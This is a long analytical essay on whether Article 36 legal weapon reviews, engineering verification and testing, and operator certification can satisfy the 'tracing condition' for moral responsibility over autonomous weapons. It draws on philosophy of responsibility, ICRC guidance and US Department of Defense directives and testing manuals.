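# Legal weapon reviews, testing and operator certification as means of tracing responsibility for autonomous weapons

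## What does the tracing condition ask for, and which procedures might supply it?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Examples include naval guns that fire on incoming missiles in automatic mode and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until their sensors find something that matches a stored target type. The person who launches such a weapon does not choose the individual target, and the people who designed it are not present when it is used. When it hits the wrong target, it may be hard to say who is responsible.

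Before armed forces use an autonomous weapon, lawyers review it, engineers test it, and training staff certify the people who will operate it. These procedures involve people with the weapon early and usually leave a document behind, so they are the obvious places to look for someone who understood what the weapon would do and knew that they would answer for it. The tracing condition is an attempt by philosophers to state exactly what that person would have to understand. It grew out of worries about how blame goes wrong.

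### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

A responsibility gap arises when nobody can fairly be held responsible for a harm. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, described the problem for machines that learn. People normally hold the maker or the operator responsible for what a machine does. If the machine's behaviour results from learning, neither can predict it, even in principle, so neither can fairly be blamed. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or live with the gap. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007. As Veluwenkamp (2022) summarises it, Sparrow argues that humanitarian law requires somebody who can justly answer for deaths in war, so a weapon that leaves nobody in that position is impermissible. Some philosophers deny that such gaps exist. Veluwenkamp replies that even then one would want the right person to have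 control. Because the original argument depends on makers and operators being unable to predict the machine, the better testers can predict a weapon's behaviour, the weaker the case that nobody could have known what it would do.

Blame can also fall on somebody who had little power to prevent the failure, usually the operator. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to a car's crumple zone, but one that protects the technology instead of the driver. One of its main cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where control-room staff shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Within two weeks, a *Los Angeles Times* headline attributed the accident primarily to human error. Elish grants that the staff made mistakes, but they had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generator and had to infer its level from another tank, which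 stayed full and misled them. Plant managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble.

A remedy for one of these problems can cause the other. Naming an operator on a certificate closes a responsibility gap on paper, but it also makes the operator a moral crumple zone if they never really understood the weapon.

### The two conditions

Campaigners and diplomats answered these worries with the phrase "meaningful human control", the kind of human control over a weapon that keeps people morally responsible for what it does. The campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty article on weapon reviews, did much to spread the phrase. The phrase had no detailed theory behind it for some years, until *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offered one with two conditions that a system must meet.

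A machine meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts around it, and would have been different if those had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate failure with an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow in the background, so it misclassified a husky in the snow. On their account, the reasons a machine tracks need not be good ones. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack and it behaves as she wanted, the weapon is under control and she is plainly culpable. Veluwenkamp partly disagrees, arguing that a machine should track the facts that really count in favour of an action, whatever motivates the person in charge.

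The tracing condition concerns people's responsibility for outcomes they may not have been able to control at the time. A drunk driver who runs someone over may have had no real control at that moment, but people still blame the driver because they trace responsibility for the crash back to the free decision to drink. *The Truth about Tracing* (Fischer and Tognazzini, 2009) explains that this is legitimate because the driver had control at the earlier moment and could reasonably be expected to know the likely results.

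Weapons differ from alcohol on that second point. Most people know how alcohol affects driving, but few people know how a target-recognition program behaves in a dust storm unless they have seen tests or received instruction. Responsibility for a strike can be traced to an earlier decision only if someone had that knowledge by the time of the decision.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven combine the drunk-driver idea with the "ownership" condition in John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 theory of moral responsibility. According to Fischer and Ravizza, people are responsible for an act only if the mental process behind it is their own, which is why brainwashing excuses them. To own the process, a person must see that their decisions have effects in the world, see that others may react morally to them because of those effects, and base both beliefs on suitable evidence. Someone who settles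 an important matter by tossing a coin owns the outcome in this sense, because they knew they were relying on chance.

Put an autonomous weapon where the coin was, and the tracing condition follows. At least one human being, somewhere in the design or use of the system, must meet both of these requirements:

- They understand, or are in a position to understand, the system's capabilities and the possible effects of its use.
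- They understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold those effects against them, given the role they occupy.

The tracing condition does not separately state Fischer and Ravizza's demand for suitable evidence, though Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do ask for a "proper" understanding, which may include it. The omission matters for weapons because a commander can be confident in a system based on a sales demonstration.

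Unlike the drunk driver case, which concerns one person at two moments, the use of a weapon involves many people and a machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of an airline pilot to show how tracing can extend to more complex cases. A pilot who flies with an automatic collision-avoidance system has a duty to check beforehand that the system will let them do what they ought to do, or to have others check it. If the pilot could have checked and did not, blame for a collision traces back to that omission. If the pilot was not at fault, having relied on engineers and inspectors as every pilot must, responsibility may trace further back to whoever failed to do their own part. Designers therefore also have a duty to build systems that users can inspect.

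### Both kinds of understanding in one head

The demand that one person meet both requirements does much of the work. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a weapon whose programmers are vividly aware of its limits. The programmers do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that commanders will take the morally relevant decisions. The commanders accept that the decisions are theirs, but for lack of training or experience they overestimate the weapon. Nobody in the story means any harm, and nothing about the weapon is unknown to its makers. There is still a responsibility gap, because the knowledge sits with one group and the sense of answerability with another. (Whether several people could satisfy the condition between them is a further dispute.)

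Legislators now describe these weapons in terms close to the example. In June 2026, the US Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft that, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, requires relevant systems to be designed so that "commanders and operators" can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". That wording places responsibility with the commanders in the example, but it does not by itself give them the programmers' knowledge.

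### How much understanding is enough?

Both requirements contain the words "understands or is in the position to understand", and the "or" can be read in two ways. On a weak reading, it is enough that an official had access to the test report and the training to follow it, even if they never opened it. On a strong reading, somebody must actually have understood. Suppose the programmers in the example had written down every limit and sent the list to a commander who was able to follow it but never looked at it. There would be a gap only on the strong reading.

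The 2018 paper does not settle the matter. When discussing programmers and commanders, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven look for a person "in the position to appreciate" the machine's limits who is also "aware" that others will attribute its behaviour to them. The person therefore need only be able to appreciate the limits, but must actually be aware of being answerable. Later paraphrases also differ. Veluwenkamp wants the person to be "adequately aware" of their role and responsibility. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a study of drivers in partly automated cars, requires only that responsibility be traceable to at least one human. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) requires that outcomes trace to a human who "understood" the system's capabilities. The same approval process could satisfy one of these wordings and fail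 another, even though they read like loose restatements of one idea.

Moral philosophers have had a similar argument about ordinary wrongdoing. In *Reasonable Foreseeability and Blameless Ignorance*, Miller divides theorists of tracing into those who require that the person actually foresaw the kind of harm that followed and those who require only that the person could reasonably have foreseen it. Miller argues against the weaker standard because a person can do everything they ought to do to inform themselves and still miss what they were able to see. Their ignorance is then blameless and excuses them, but the weaker standard would blame them anyway. An official who orders every sensible test, studies the results and overlooks a pattern in them seems to be in this position.

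An official who signs without reading the file can still be to blame, provided he knew what it was likely to contain. In one of Miller's cases, a doctor knows that patients' files often list allergies but declines to look at one, and then prescribes a drug that the patient cannot tolerate. The doctor is to blame even on the stricter standard, because he knew what sort of risk he was running, even though he did not know about the allergy.

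Actual understanding does not require foreseeing the particular accident. Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, argued that tracing fails in many cases that seem to suit it, because the person could not have known at the earlier time what their choice would lead to. One example is Jeff, who sets out at fifteen to become a jerk and as a middle-aged manager lays people off cruelly. Fischer and Tognazzini reply that it is enough that Jeff could foresee treating some people badly, even if he could not foresee the layoffs. By the same logic, a tester need not have foreseen a strike on a particular bus, only that the weapon misidentifies some civilian vehicles as military ones. It is harder to say how general the foreseen outcome can be. Everybody foresees that weapons sometimes go wrong, so if that were enough, everybody would meet the condition.

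Tiffany (2025) objects more radically in *Transferred Culpability and the Problem of Voluntary Intoxication*, rejecting all tracing accounts on the view that fault must exist at the time of the act. If that is right, an official who approves a weapon's development or fielding might be responsible for signing carelessly but not for the deaths that came later.

However, tracing is only partly about blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that it also requires people, somewhere between design and use, who are able and willing to act before harm is done. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) goes further and treats the real task as closing a "control-gap", which means building systems whose level of risk is morally acceptable. This need to prevent harm is the best argument for the strong reading, because a file that nobody has opened may help an inquiry find someone at fault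 but cannot stop a launch. The drawback of the strong reading is that it will find more gaps, and a government that adopts it has to admit to them.

The aim of prevention also explains why Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven put little trust in formal duties. Mark Roorda argued that commanders who follow NATO's existing targeting procedures keep enough control over autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that a procedure can require a commander to assess a weapon without making the commander able to do so, and that people who rely on computers may come to feel less responsible for the results. They therefore call for training that ensures commanders understand well what these weapons can and cannot do. In a passage on automated cars, they also call for new systems of licensing for users.

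### Four procedures that might supply it

The knowledge in question is considerable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow a list from Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, of what a general must consider before deploying an autonomous weapon:

- its range, accuracy and explosive power compared with those of human-operated weapons, and the possible presence of civilians
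- its ability to comply with humanitarian law in that particular battlespace
- whether the mission calls for closer human supervision
- whether staff could deactivate it immediately
- whether the enemy could tamper with its software or take it over
- how well trained its operators are

No general can work all of this out alone. The need for supervision can be assessed only once the mission is known, but procedures that armed forces already run could supply much of the rest.

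In a legal review, a state determines whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires the treaty's parties to conduct these reviews. Some states outside the Protocol, including the United States, have an equivalent. Legal reviews are relevant to Saxon's point about humanitarian law.

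In engineering verification and validation (V&V), verification checks whether a system matches its specification, and validation checks whether it does what its users need in its intended setting. A weapon can pass verification and fail validation if whoever wrote the specification left out something its users need.

Test and evaluation (T&E) can measure a weapon's accuracy, its resistance to tampering and how long it takes to shut down, but only under the conditions that the testers try. Developmental tests take place while engineers are still building the system, and operational tests examine it in realistic use by typical operators.

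Operator certification is a formal statement that named people have had the training to use a given system properly. It is the only one of these procedures that assesses people rather than weapons.

The United States applies all of these procedures to autonomous weapons under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. Its stated purposes include reducing the probability and consequences of failures, so it shares the preventive aim of tracing. The department first issued the directive in 2012, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) dates the latest revision to January 2023. According to the think-tank report *Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered another update within 90 days. No new text seems to be public as of early December.

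None of these procedures began as a test of tracing, and the philosophical literature has no agreed test to lend them. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, complains that the concept still gives too little explicit guidance for practice. Calvert and colleagues have tried to score tracing for automated cars, by going through the people involved and estimating how far each can exert meaningful control. For weapons procedures, five plain questions will do:

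1. Does someone come to understand the system?
2. Does that person know that they will answer for it?
3. Is it the same person?
4. Does this happen before use?
5. Can an outsider confirm it from the record?

Questions 1 to 3 come from the 2018 paper, and the questions about timing and the record are additions. The timing question follows from the aim of prevention, since a person who first understands the weapon at the inquiry is too late to prevent the harm. The record question goes beyond the tracing condition. An official could meet the condition by understanding a weapon thoroughly and accepting responsibility for it, but without a written record, a court or a bereaved family could not tell that official from one who signed without reading.

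## What does a legal weapon review examine, and what record does it leave?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires legal weapon reviews. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must "determine whether its employment would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the Protocol or by any other international law that binds the state. The article does not specify who conducts the review, what evidence reviewers need or what they must write down, and governments have settled these points differently.

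### Who has to review weapons

*Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) reports that more than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, though evidence of actual reviews exists for far fewer. The United States is not a party, but it reviews weapons under a policy older than the treaty. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (International Committee of the Red Cross, 2006) dates the American system to 1974, three years before the Protocol. US Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough describe the current rules in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. Pentagon directives require an authorised attorney to review every new or modified weapon, and Directive 3000.09 repeats the requirement for autonomous ones.

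The United States has also stated that it does not regard Article 36 as customary law, the unwritten law that binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. Israel, which also has not joined the treaty containing Article 36, praises legal reviews as the best way to keep unlawful weapons out of a state's arsenal, but does not accept a duty to conduct them. Buchan thinks both states have a narrower duty anyway, because every state must "respect and ensure respect" for humanitarian law and can hardly do so if it sends a weapon into battle without checking it. This duty would apply only just before fielding and would cover only humanitarian law, whereas Article 36 applies from the first study of a weapon and covers all the international law that binds the state, including human rights law.

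A state that buys a weapon abroad must conduct its own review. The ICRC says the buyer cannot rely on the manufacturer's opinion or another government's, and should obtain all relevant data before signing the contract. This matters for autonomous weapons because the buyer's lawyers may be the only people on its side who ask how the software behaves.

### The steps of a review

Most accounts of the procedure draw on the ICRC's 2006 guide. The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* reported in 2019 that an update was coming, but Buchan still uses the 2006 text.

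A reviewer first asks whether the item is a weapon, means or method of warfare. The ICRC interprets these terms broadly, to include "non-lethal" weapons and old designs that a state is acquiring for the first time. A "means" of warfare can be equipment that harms nobody by itself but directly affects a force's ability to attack. A "method" is a way of using weapons, such as bombing from high altitude.

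It is difficult to decide how much of an autonomous system a review should cover beyond the explosive itself. The Netherlands and Switzerland include a missile's targeting sensor in the review of the missile. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome air defence as a single weapon system because the steps from detecting a rocket to intercepting it form an unbroken chain. Buchan also counts Israel's Lavender as a means of warfare. Lavender sifts data to mark suspected militants as potential targets for human analysts to check. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so it might not review software like Lavender.

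The reviewer then establishes how the armed forces expect to use the weapon, because the review concerns its "normal or expected use". Article 36 does not require a state to foresee every possible misuse, since soldiers can misuse almost any weapon. The ICRC lists the facts the reviewer needs to assess normal use: a full technical description, the intended targets, the accuracy and failure rate of the targeting mechanism, the area the weapon affects, the wounds it causes and the likely death rate among its victims.

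With the facts in hand, the reviewer applies the law, roughly in this order:

1. Does a treaty or customary rule ban or restrict this particular weapon? Such rules cover poison, chemical and biological weapons and blinding lasers, among others. No treaty yet bans autonomous weapons as such.
2. Would the weapon cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering? The reviewer weighs its effects on the body against its military purpose.
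3. Is it indiscriminate by nature? A weapon fails here if nobody can direct it at a specific military objective, or if nobody can limit its effects as the law requires.
4. Would it cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment? The United States appears to have objected persistently to this rule.
5. If no existing rule covers the weapon, does it offend "the principles of humanity" or "the dictates of public conscience"? These phrases come from the Martens clause, a provision in treaties on the law of war since 1899.

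Lawyers disagree about the last step, the Martens clause. The ICRC treats the clause as a test that a weapon can fail. Buchan replies that state practice does not support this, and that the clause only helps lawyers interpret other rules. The dispute matters for autonomous weapons because some campaigners argue that killing by machine violates the public conscience, however accurate the machine is.

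The words "in some or all circumstances" mean that a reviewer can approve a weapon with conditions, as well as approve or refuse it outright. An incendiary weapon, for example, may be lawful against an empty building but unlawful against people. Buchan proposes approving an autonomous incendiary weapon on condition that forces use it only against structures and vehicles with nobody in or near them.

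### What changes when the weapon selects the target

These steps do not determine whether a particular attack is lawful, which depends on three further rules. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precautions in attack require attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm. Colonel Damian Copeland of the Australian Defence Force explains in the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024) that a traditional review does not normally extend to these rules. The review establishes that a weapon can be used lawfully, and commanders and operators are then responsible for using it that way.

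That division of labour makes sense for a rifle because the person holding it can tell a soldier from a farmer, so the reviewer does not need to assess whether the rifle can. *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* (Boulanin, 2015) contrasts this with automated weapons, whose lawful use depends mainly on whether the system itself can function within the targeting rules. If a loitering munition has to distinguish army lorries from civilian ones, nobody will be judging whether the target is lawful when the munition dives. The reviewer has to make that judgement in advance for every lorry the munition is likely to meet, whereas soldiers used to make it one lorry at a time.

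The scope of a review depends on which tasks the armed forces hand over to the machine. Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano argue in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) that the review should cover targeting rules when a system makes the targeting assessment on its own. If a commander still weighs the likely civilian harm before launch, the reviewer can concentrate on whether the weapon recognises its targets. Boulanin thought in 2015 that commanders had to judge proportionality themselves, because no weapon of the time could weigh military advantage against civilian harm.

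Where forces use a weapon matters as much as what it does. According to the ICRC (2026), militaries already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally in places without civilians and often under human supervision, but those limits have been loosening recently. A reviewer could treat mistaken attacks on civilians as a remote possibility for a naval gun that fires at incoming missiles, but they are the main thing to review for a munition that searches for vehicles on a public road.

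Copeland proposes adding a "functional review" to the traditional steps. For each targeting function the software performs, the reviewer identifies the governing rule and decides what standard of compliance the law requires. The reviewer then describes the situations in which forces will use the function, obtains performance data and assesses the legal risk in each situation. The reviewer should also determine how much human control the weapon needs, confirm the lines of human responsibility, and identify any problems with reliability, predictability or explainability. Testers run the function through realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactics, because they may find that the weapon can perform it lawfully in open desert but not in a town. Australia has included the functional review in its guide for military lawyers and in March 2024 planned to try it out over the following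 one to two years.

The standard of compliance is the hardest part to supply. Backstrom and Henderson point out in a 2012 article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, quoted by Boulanin, that no single pass/fail test can establish reliability, because every reliability figure has statistical confidence bounds. A lawyer therefore needs engineers to provide an error rate, its margin of uncertainty and the conditions in which they measured it. The law, however, does not set an acceptable error rate. Boulanin asks whether a system should identify the correct target 80 or 100 per cent of the time, and concludes that the answer depends on the target, the weapon's effects and the surroundings.

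Someone has to decide how many mistaken strikes are tolerable, and legal training alone is not enough to make that decision. If the tracing condition is to lead to anyone in the review process, it should lead to the person who accepted that number. If the reviewers write only that the weapon "complies with the principle of distinction", they leave no record of that decision.

Lawyers also have to be involved early enough to get the information they need. Boulanin notes that a complex weapon's software can run to millions of lines of code, which are extremely difficult for a legal reviewer to assess after the fact. Boulanin recommends giving the lawyers some technical training and teaching the engineers some law so that they can take it into account in the design. The ICRC also recommends that the reviewing authority have the power to order tests itself. A reviewer without that power has to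 rely on what the project team chose to measure.

### Who takes part, and who signs

Boulanin's 2015 comparison of national procedures includes the four below. The table shows them as they stood then.

| State | Who carries out the review | Engineers and doctors | Result | Written record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | A steering group in the defence ministry, under its international law branch | Equipment and planning staff sit in the group, which calls in medical experts | A recommendation that does not bind the ministry | Findings and recommendations; access case by case |
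| Sweden | An independent delegation, whose members the government chooses | Arms-technology and medical experts are members | Approval or non-approval, without binding force | Decisions, open to public request unless classified; a yearly report to the government |
| United Kingdom | Military lawyers from the army, navy and air force | The lawyers consult engineers, scientists and medical experts | Formal legal advice, which the lawyers sign | The written advice, which a second lawyer checks |
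| United States | Lawyers of the military service that wants the weapon | Engineers, software developers and safety officers may take part | Approval, approval with conditions, or disapproval | Documentation of every review, mostly closed to outsiders |

In the British procedure, the experts must confirm that the information in the advice is correct before the lawyers sign. Boulanin describes this as joint ownership of the process. An investigator can later question the experts, who vouched for the facts, and the lawyers, who vouched for the law, but the procedure does not require anyone to vouch for both.

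In Sweden the engineers and doctors belong to the reviewing body, so the people who understand the weapon also share in the decision. But because a committee decides, any member can say that the decision was collective. The older Belgian system that the ICRC describes combines the two approaches. A committee of specialists advises the head of defence, who is personally responsible for acting on the advice. An arrangement like this makes responsibility easier to trace, provided the head of defence reads more than the committee's conclusion.

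McKee and Colclough report that the US Army's National Security Law Division reviews weapons on behalf of the Judge Advocate General, the Army's senior lawyer. Under the Army rules that the ICRC studied, the Surgeon General supplied medical advice on request. Reviews of complex weapons involve meetings with the programme manager and perhaps outside experts, but a service lawyer may review a weapon alone if the files contain a precedent or a similar weapon. A lone review seems reasonable for a new rifle cartridge but is riskier for autonomous weapons, since two munitions with the same warhead and airframe can carry software that recognises targets quite differently.

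When a review's result is not binding, the reviewer is less clearly responsible for the weapon, because the ministry may go ahead regardless and the reviewer can reasonably think of the decision as somebody else's. In the ICRC's view, acquiring a weapon without a favourable ruling is hard to justify, and Switzerland makes its final procurement decision depend on one.

The ICRC recommends that reviewers keep an archive of all their opinions. Australia's rules required a register with a copy of every legal review, and the US rules required permanent files. The US Air Force instruction of 1994 indicates what evidence reviewers expected: the weapon's range, speed, materials, fragments and accuracy, its desired effect, and the nature of the injuries, with medical data where available. These headings suit a bomb, but they would not cover how often a recognition program mistakes a bus for a troop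 carrier, unless the reviewer took "accuracy" to include that.

The sources disagree about whether outsiders can read the records of American reviews. The ICRC, relying on a 2001 presentation by the Army lawyer W. Hays Parks, states that most reviews were unclassified and open to freedom-of-information requests. Boulanin wrote in 2015 that the records are classified because they contain company data and military secrets. Practice may have changed between those dates, or the two sources may be describing different kinds of weapon.

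The ICRC wants records kept so that reviewers decide similar cases alike and can consult the earlier opinion when someone modifies a weapon. Boulanin wants them kept so that nobody overlooks a restriction. Records that serve these purposes may still leave out who knew about a weakness and who decided to accept it.

### When a modification calls for a new review

An approval covers the weapon that the reviewers examined, but engineers can change an autonomous weapon with a software update. The ICRC calls for a new review when a modification alters a weapon's function, when anyone modifies a weapon that has already passed, and when new evidence emerges about its performance or effects. Buchan sets a higher threshold and requires a "material change", such as turning software that defends a state's own networks into software that pursues attackers into the attackers' own networks. Making a drone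 smaller and lighter to save fuel would not count. Vestner and Borgesano propose a similar line between "significant" and "minor" changes, from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of the law on cyber operations. They admit that the line is difficult to draw in practice.

McKee and Colclough report a scenario from a May 2025 symposium in which the enemy puts tyres on its tanks and the attacking side's sensors stop recognising them. The attackers need to retrain their target-recognition program, possibly within hours. Under Army rules, soldiers invalidate the original legal opinion if they substantially change a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects. The update appears to change neither, because the weapon is still meant to destroy tanks. But the retrained program might also identify a civilian lorry carrying tyres as a tank, and nobody will know until someone tests for it. McKee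 and Colclough want the Army to decide when retraining requires a new review, and they doubt that one central office can keep up with such rapid changes.

Australia's revised guide extends reviews across the life of an autonomous weapon, including what Copeland calls a governance stage to monitor its legality while it is in service. Buchan denies that Article 36 requires continuous review. Whoever is right about the law, the Australian approach is better for tracing responsibility. A reviewer who understood the first version of a program may not know what the fourth version does, in which case the original signature is no evidence about the weapon that forces launched. The ICRC's rule on new evidence also helps because it applies even if nobody has altered the weapon, so repeated misidentifications in the field would be enough to reopen the review.

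### A type of weapon or a particular attack?

Legal reviews judge a type of weapon in its expected use, so an approval does not establish that any given attack was lawful. If an approved munition later destroys a bus and kills passengers, the commander's lawyer can cite the approval, and the reviewer can correctly answer that the review did not assess that attack. On this view, the review contributes little to tracing responsibility, because other people made the choices that led to the deaths, and they made them after the review.

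Defenders of reviews can reply that the conditions attached to an approval can affect those later choices. When a weapon is lawful only in some situations, the ICRC wants reviewers to attach conditions and armed forces to write them into the rules of engagement or operating procedures. Buchan gives the example of an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun. In tests, it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer passes these findings to commanders so that they use the vehicle only where it can reliably make that distinction.

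Conditions like these would help investigators divide responsibility. If a commander ignores a written warning and sends the vehicle racing across rough ground in a storm, responsibility for a wrongful killing traces to that decision. If the vehicle kills a civilian at low speed on a clear day, the commander relied on the approval as intended, and an investigator has reason to look at the people who tested and approved the vehicle.

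The reply works only if the conditions are binding, and they may not be. The ICRC speaks of "conditions or comments". Australia's 2024 guide, as Buchan quotes it, allows a reviewer to find a weapon generally lawful "with the following employment considerations", and Buchan's own vehicle comes with a checklist of considerations. A commander can take a consideration into account and still go ahead without breaking a rule.

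Some limits are also hard to turn into orders. At a 2018 meeting summarised in Digital Watch's *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies* (2018), Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency raised the problem that a system soon becomes unpredictable outside its "design space", the setting its makers intended for it. Nothing on the ground marks where that space ends. Commanders can see rain and can cap a vehicle's speed, but they cannot easily tell whether a village resembles the places in the training data.

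Finally, someone has to tell users the conditions for which a weapon has been reviewed. Participants at a 2023 expert meeting saw a need to ensure that users and their legal advisers understand these conditions, according to a report that Buchan quotes. If the conditions stay in the lawyer's file, the commander is no better informed about them than if there had been no review.

### Putting the five questions to a legal review

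According to Buchan, reviewers need not be engineers, but they must understand a system well enough to follow its training process, test results and likely effects. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* makes full understanding a requirement for a review. With many AI systems, perhaps nobody can meet that requirement. Buchan notes that developers cannot always explain why a neural network behaves as it does, so a good test score may be "more luck than judgement". A system may also meet situations that its training data did not cover, or keep learning after the tests. In Buchan's view, engineers who cannot satisfy the reviewer on these points should expect the reviewer to impose strict limits on the weapon or refuse it.

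Tracing requires somewhat less understanding than this. A reviewer who knows that a weapon confuses some civilian vehicles with military ones, and roughly how often and in what conditions, understands its capabilities and possible effects well enough to be responsible for approving it, even without knowing why the network makes the mistake. A diligent reviewer with good data could learn this much, but a lawyer working alone from a precedent probably would not.

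Reviewers are less likely to think that they will answer for what the weapon does, because they answer only for a legal opinion, which in Germany and Sweden does not bind the government. Boulanin's checklist for reviews includes the question of whether using the weapon could create a responsibility gap, and Copeland's functional review includes confirming the lines of human responsibility. Either would prompt the reviewer to identify who answers for the weapon, but that person need not be the reviewer. If it is the commander, the same person will both understand the weapon and answer for it only if the commander also learns what the reviewer learned.

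The greatest strength of legal reviews is their timing. The US system requires a final review before the first production contract, and the Army requires one before fielding. Reviewers therefore make their findings while there is still time to stop or restrict the weapon, except when it is changed in the field.

To confirm any of this, an outsider needs access to the file and a sufficiently detailed opinion from the reviewer. An opinion that sets out the test results, gives the error rate and explains why the reviewer accepted it is good evidence that the reviewer understood the weapon. A signed statement that the weapon is lawful shows only who signed it. Either document satisfies Article 36, as long as the state has actually determined whether the weapon is lawful.

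## What can verification and testing show about how an autonomous weapon will behave?

The engineers and testers who give a legal reviewer error rates are the people most likely to understand what a weapon can do, which the first half of the tracing condition requires. But there are limits to what anyone can learn from tests, and some of them follow from simple arithmetic.

### From requirements to retesting

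Testing starts with a written requirement, because testers need to know what counts as failure. "Recognises tanks" is too vague to test. A testable requirement would specify the model of tank, the distance, the light, and how often the weapon may mistake a civilian lorry for that tank.

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, expects this to help settle how safe a weapon must be before officials approve it. The directive gives no figure. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements, which hit people or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to attack, to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The requirement is the natural place to record who decided what is acceptable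 for a given weapon.

Engineers next verify that what they have built matches the requirement. In conventional software a programmer writes the rules, so an engineer can check the lines of code that govern a decision. Software that learns is harder to check. According to the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, such software derives its logic from patterns in its training data, and several training runs on the same data may produce different programs. Because no programmer wrote the rule by which it recognises a tank, engineers cannot find that rule in the code. They verify the learned part mostly by running it on examples and counting the mistakes.

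Developmental tests cover the components first and then the whole weapon. Much of the Pentagon's recent guidance concerns this stage. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* of DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, lists a February 2025 guidebook on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems, and the Department of Defense (2025) completed another for autonomous systems that September. According to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, manuals set out what testing is required and guidebooks explain to practitioners how to do it.

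The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets the general rules for operational tests, and Manual 5000.101 adds rules for systems that use AI. Testers measure how often the system performs its task correctly and how often it does something unintended. They also assess how well users can predict and interpret its actions, including when it leaves the conditions in which it should perform well, and whether users can spot odd behaviour in time to react. A weapon that recognises targets well could still do badly on this second set of measures if its operators cannot tell when to distrust it.

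Live-fire tests examine how lethal a weapon is and how well it survives attack. For AI-enabled systems, they must include attacks on the AI itself, such as "data poisoning", in which an enemy corrupts the data the system learns from, and "evasion", in which the enemy shows the sensors something designed to fool them.

Testing continues after the weapon enters service. Under Section 3 of the directive, engineers and testers must subject later changes to appropriate verification and validation (V&V) and test and evaluation (T&E) to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". They also look for new "operating states". A loitering munition might have separate states for searching, tracking and attacking. If an update let it go from searching straight to attacking, the Pentagon's director of operational testing could order a new test of the whole system.

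A retest that concentrates on safety features could miss a change in how the weapon recognizes targets, because the abort command may still work in a munition that has begun to confuse buses with troop carriers. The directive partly covers this. It requires the service that owns the weapon to monitor for changes in the design or surroundings that call for more testing, to maintain "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will avoid unintended engagements. Scharre connects this provision with the brittleness of AI, its tendency to fail when circumstances change.

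The directive also requires testers to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms using new data. This is useful when an enemy changes how its tanks look, for example by putting tyres on them. But the faster a service updates its weapons, the less test evidence it has about the version it is using.

### Why testers withhold a dataset from developers

For the learned part of a weapon, the quality of a test depends largely on the examples testers use. Manual 5000.101 distinguishes four kinds of dataset.

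| Dataset | Purpose | Relation to the developers |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaches the program its task | Developers train on it; nobody may use it to evaluate operational performance |
| Validation | Checks how well the program is learning, and helps to tune the settings that control learning | Comes from the same population as the training data |
| Test | Measures capabilities and limitations once learning is complete | Developers and testers share it |
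| Independent test | Measures how the program copes with realistic data it has never met | Testers withhold it from the developers |

The independent set is needed because a program can do well on familiar examples without having learned anything that carries over to others. This can happen even when developers do not cheat. Suppose they test the program on a shared set of pictures, adjust it, test it again and keep the version with the best score. After fifty rounds they have selected a program that suits those particular pictures, so its score on them will overstate how well it does on others.

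The manual therefore forbids any overlap between the independent set and the other three. The set must represent real operations, allow for misleading or faulty inputs, and include examples both like and unlike the training data. Testers should also enlarge it over time. This helps because developers who receive a new score from the same set after every update gradually learn which changes raise their score, even if the set is kept secret.

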